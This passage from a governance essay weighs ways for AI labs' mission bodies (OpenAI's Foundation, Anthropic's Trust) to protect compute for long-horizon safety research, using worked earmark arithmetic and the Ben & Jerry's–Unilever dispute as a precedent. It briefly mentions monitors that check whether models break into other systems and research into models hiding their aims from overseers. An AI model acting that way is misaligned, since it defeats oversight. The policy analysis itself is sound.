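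This committee would hear from someone other than the managers, which OpenAI's old directors badly needed, but the reports would be about safeguards. An auditor who tests whether the monitors notice a model breaking into other systems has no particular reason to ask how many processors the long-horizon researchers have. The budget might come up if the monitoring failed because the team was short of staff, and the committee could then press for more people. That would help to protect current models, much as a release test does, but might take researchers away from longer-term work.

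The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so even the findings about safeguards may be hard to compare between companies. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they could add figures for compute and staff.

Embedded evaluators might learn more about the budget, because people who work inside a lab for months tend to hear which teams are waiting for processors. Outsiders with enough access can find things that a company has missed, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring. The evaluators' contracts would determine whether they could pass on what they heard to a trustee. A mission body could ask for those contracts to also require a quarterly table of compute and staff by purpose. Until they do, it should expect to learn little about how the lab divides its resources, though a good deal about whether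 today's models are under control.

### An earmark worked through

An earmark reserves a share of compute in advance, so that the safety team does not have to win it again every quarter. OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent was an attempt at one, but it left most of the necessary terms undefined. Here is how a board might define a floor of 10 per cent for safety:

| Term | Definition | What it guards against |
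|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Processor-hours that approved safety projects actually used, adjusted for chip speed | Counting unspent budgets or obsolete machines at full value |
| Denominator | All the lab's processor-hours, including those that serve customers | Shrinking the base by moving compute to products |
| Period | Each quarter | Leaving everything to the last year |
| Remedy | The lab repays any shortfall in the next quarter with a quarter extra; if it still falls short, it may not start another large training run until it has repaid | Having to choose between dismissal and doing nothing |

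Suppose the lab uses 1,000 units of compute a quarter, 400 of them to serve customers. A floor of 10 per cent of all compute is then 100 units. If the board applied the 10 per cent only to research and training, the floor would be 60 units, and it would drop to 40 if managers moved another 200 units to customers.

If safety projects get only 70 of their 100 units, the lab owes them the missing 30 plus a 25 per cent penalty, or 37.5 units on top of the next quarter's 100. The penalty is 7.5 units, less than 1 per cent of the lab's compute. A board would be unlikely to fire a CEO over 30 units, but it can insist on such a small repayment every time. If managers still refused to repay, the directors would have to enforce the ban on new training runs. They might eventually have to consider dismissal, but they could then explain their reasons to the staff in a sentence.

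A fixed share can also be wrong. If the share is 10 per cent of compute and the safety researchers have useful experiments for only 6, the other 4 will sit idle or go to unnecessary runs. Four per cent of Anthropic's compute cost about $360 million in the first half of 2026. A rigid floor could also hinder the response to an emergency, such as those that led both labs to reassign people to security within weeks in 2026. The board could let managers borrow the reserved compute for one quarter if they gave the committee a reason, though some managers would then claim an emergency every quarter.

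### How relabelling empties an earmark

The weakest part of this floor is the word "safety". If a lab counts 6 points of product testing towards the 10, it needs to give only 4 to long-horizon safety research. Each extra point of testing lets managers cut a point from long-horizon research without breaking the rule.

The table assumes that managers would give long-horizon research 2 per cent if there were no floor, and that commercial needs determine how much testing they do.

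| Product testing | Long-horizon research without a floor | Long-horizon research under the 10% floor | Gain from the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 7% | 5 points |
| 6% | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 8% | 2% | 2% | None |
| 10% | 2% | 2% | None |

The floor stops helping long-horizon research once the lab's products need a lot of testing. More capable models will probably need more testing, and monitoring alone might be enough to meet the floor. If monitors need as much compute as OpenAI estimated, they could take up a tenth of a lab's compute, and the lab could then meet the floor without doing any safety research.

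The board could instead reserve 4 per cent for long-horizon research, excluding any work the company needs to release or run a current product. Research into how a future model might hide its aims from its overseers would count, but pre-release tests, monitors and training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests would not. Some projects would fall in between, such as attempts to interpret a model's internal workings, which can help engineers fix a current product as well as control a later one. Somebody has to rule on these one by one, and if managers do it they will rule in their own favour, so the earmark depends on the committee having technical staff.

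### Approving the annual budget

A budget vote seems to give the directors more influence than an earmark, because they would see how all the compute is divided and could reject the plan. How much influence they gain depends on what happens after they reject it.

Suppose a lab's managers want to give long-horizon research 2 per cent of the budget, last year's share was 4 per cent, and the board wants 20. If the directors can only accept or reject the managers' plan, the outcome depends on what happens after a rejection. If last year's shares stay in force, the managers will propose 4 per cent again and the board will gain nothing by refusing. If the lab is left with no budget, rejection is a threat much like dismissal, too destructive to use over a few percentage points. But if the rules give long-horizon research 10 per cent whenever the two sides fail to agree, the managers must offer at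 least 10, so the default amounts to an earmark.

Directors who can amend individual budget lines are in a better position, because they can set a line at 8 per cent and approve the rest. They need to know enough to say which line should shrink.

Managers could comply with a budget vote in name only by presenting a plan with very broad categories, or by leaving much of the compute unassigned. Suppose the approved budget assigns 70 per cent of the compute and keeps 30 per cent as "flex" capacity for requests during the year. A safety team with 8 per cent of the assigned compute and none of the flex would get 5.6 per cent of the total. The directors would also need a rule about transfers, such as requiring managers to report any change of more than one percentage point.

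This would also slow the lab the most. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter even in 2023, so an annual plan would soon be out of date. A part-time board would then have to approve changes all year or let them go ahead without approval. Directors who have voted for a budget may also find it awkward to criticise it six months later.

### Money that the mission body spends itself

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of a company that was worth $852 billion in the spring of 2026, so its stake is worth roughly $220 billion on paper. If it could sell 1 per cent of that stake a year, it would have about $2.2 billion to spend, or a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. It could pay universities or independent institutes to do long-horizon safety research, and OpenAI's managers could not block the funding. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable assets.

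A few mission-driven owners already give money away on a large scale. The nonprofit that owns the clothing company Patagonia has distributed more than $210 million since 2022 to fight climate change, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). But Patagonia has no outside investors who could object to this.

Outside researchers can use funding to rent processors, but they cannot study an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, and some of the most important experiments require that access. As long as the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, they could try to arrange it.

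Managers might also respond to the grants by doing less long-horizon research themselves. If the lab was using 4 units of compute on this research and the Foundation paid for 3 more elsewhere, managers could cut the lab's share to 1, leaving the total at 4. The Foundation could make its grants conditional on the company keeping up its own effort, but it would need reliable reports to check this.

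A body that spends money can also spend it badly. Fried and Reiter mention that a watchdog complained to the US tax authorities about a $104,000 payment from Ben & Jerry's foundation to a nonprofit run by Anuradha Mittal, who was a trustee of the foundation and chaired the company's independent board. A complaint is not a finding of wrongdoing, but trustees who choose researchers will often know them, and could hardly avoid it in a field as small as long-horizon safety.

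### How a yearly payment ended at Ben & Jerry's

For a quarter of a century, Ben & Jerry's combined a consultative budget review with an earmark. Under the 2000 merger agreement, Unilever kept control of the company's finances and appointed the CEO, who presented a business plan each year to Unilever and the independent board. They had to try in good faith to agree on it, and if they could not, Unilever decided.

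Legally, then, the board could delay a plan but not change one. It may still have had some influence, because a parent company may concede a point it could have won to avoid a dispute. Fried and Reiter cite a later lawsuit in which the board said that the CEO had proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open.

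The earmark was more precise. Ben & Jerry's had earlier given 7.5 per cent of its pretax profits to its charitable foundation, according to *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025). The merger terms replaced this with a charitable contribution that started at $1.1 million a year and rose with producer prices and with growth since 1999 in the volume of ice cream sold. If prices had risen by half and sales volume had doubled, the payment would have been $3.3 million. Lower sales could not reduce it below the starting amount adjusted for prices. Volume was a sensible basis because a parent company can shift profits around in its accounts more easily than it can conceal how much ice cream was sold.

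The independent board divided the money among the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, employees' local projects and other charities. By 2025 the foundation was receiving about $5 million a year.

The foundation sometimes spent this money in ways no manager would have chosen. It supported Migrant Justice, a farmworkers' group, while the group was considering a boycott of Ben & Jerry's. The company responded with a human rights programme that farmworkers designed, according to the foundation's own account (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2026). This is a good example of what independent money can do that a request to managers cannot.

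The merger terms gave much weaker protection against the payments ending. The company had to contribute for at least ten years. After that, it had to continue only while the foundation's "activities and performance" remained reasonably acceptable to Unilever. The foundation's trustees also could not disparage the company, and Unilever could object to new trustees on reasonable grounds.

In April 2025, Unilever threatened to stop the payments unless the foundation agreed to an expedited audit. Fried and Reiter date the cut to June, when Unilever said the trustees had continued "to resist basic oversight". The foundation dates the decision to April and blames Magnum, the company Unilever was setting up to take over its ice cream brands. In a statement carried by Barchart, Ben & Jerry's described the audit as a matter of good governance before the separation. The foundation calls the governance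 review a pretext and says Magnum never disclosed the promised audit.

The foundation won a court's permission to join the independent directors' lawsuit (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). In July 2026 it announced that it would suspend operations at the end of the year unless the court ruled in its favour. It had also been told to leave its office. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

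Six weeks later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it intended to replace the foundation entirely. Days earlier, a judge had dismissed part of the lawsuit but let several claims about corporate control and money continue (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The court may still find that the company owes the payments.

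Van den Hoek concluded in spring 2025 that the board's protected seats had been surprisingly resilient and far more effective than contractual promises. By January 2026, every independent director had left those seats. Her comparison still partly holds, because the promised money stopped about half a year before the directors lost their seats.

For AI labs, the most useful detail of the Ben & Jerry's case may be who could fire whom. Unilever replaced Ben & Jerry's CEO, David Stever, in 2025. Ben & Jerry's said in court documents that Unilever did so because of his commitment to the social mission and his willingness to work with the independent board, according to Fox Business' *Ben & Jerry's cries foul as parent company fires CEO for political activism*. If that is true, managers could see that they might lose their jobs for cooperating with the board. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's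 Trust can replace directors but have no earmark. If either had one, it could back the earmark with its removal power, which the independent board at Ben & Jerry's never had.

### The case for leaving research to the scientists

All of this assumes that a mission body would improve the research budget, but its influence might make the budget worse. The lab's scientists know which experiments are ready, which have failed elsewhere and which researchers can be trusted with a large run. Trustees from law, public health or central banking do not know this, and a staff of four would know only part of it.

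Suppose 30% of the experiments the scientists choose succeed, compared with 20% of those the trustees choose. If the scientists choose 100 experiments, they get 30 successes. If the trustees fund 150 experiments but choose them all themselves, they also get 30, so the lab spends 50% more for the same number of successes. If the trustees funded 150 and let the scientists choose, they could get 45.

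Interference may also discourage the people it is meant to help. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate puts less effort into finding good projects when a well-informed superior is likely to overrule him. A safety researcher who expects the committee's staff to rewrite her plans may stop proposing unusual ones. She can also leave for another lab, as many of OpenAI's safety researchers did.

Fried and Reiter would add that a company cannot easily reward trustees for choosing well. Investors also cannot replace trustees who choose badly, except at Anthropic, where a supermajority of stockholders could remove them. An earmark gives trustees steadier influence over the lab than the threat of firing the CEO does, so their mistakes would also last longer.

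But the scientists and the trustees may disagree about aims as well as facts. Suppose all 20 of the trustees' successes concerned the control of future systems, but only 15 of the scientists' 30 did. The trustees' choices would then serve the mission better, given the same number of experiments. Expertise does not settle how much a lab should spend on a danger that its customers will not pay to reduce. A board can reasonably decide that question and leave the choice of experiments to the researchers, as long as someone independent occasionally checks that the experiments still address the danger.
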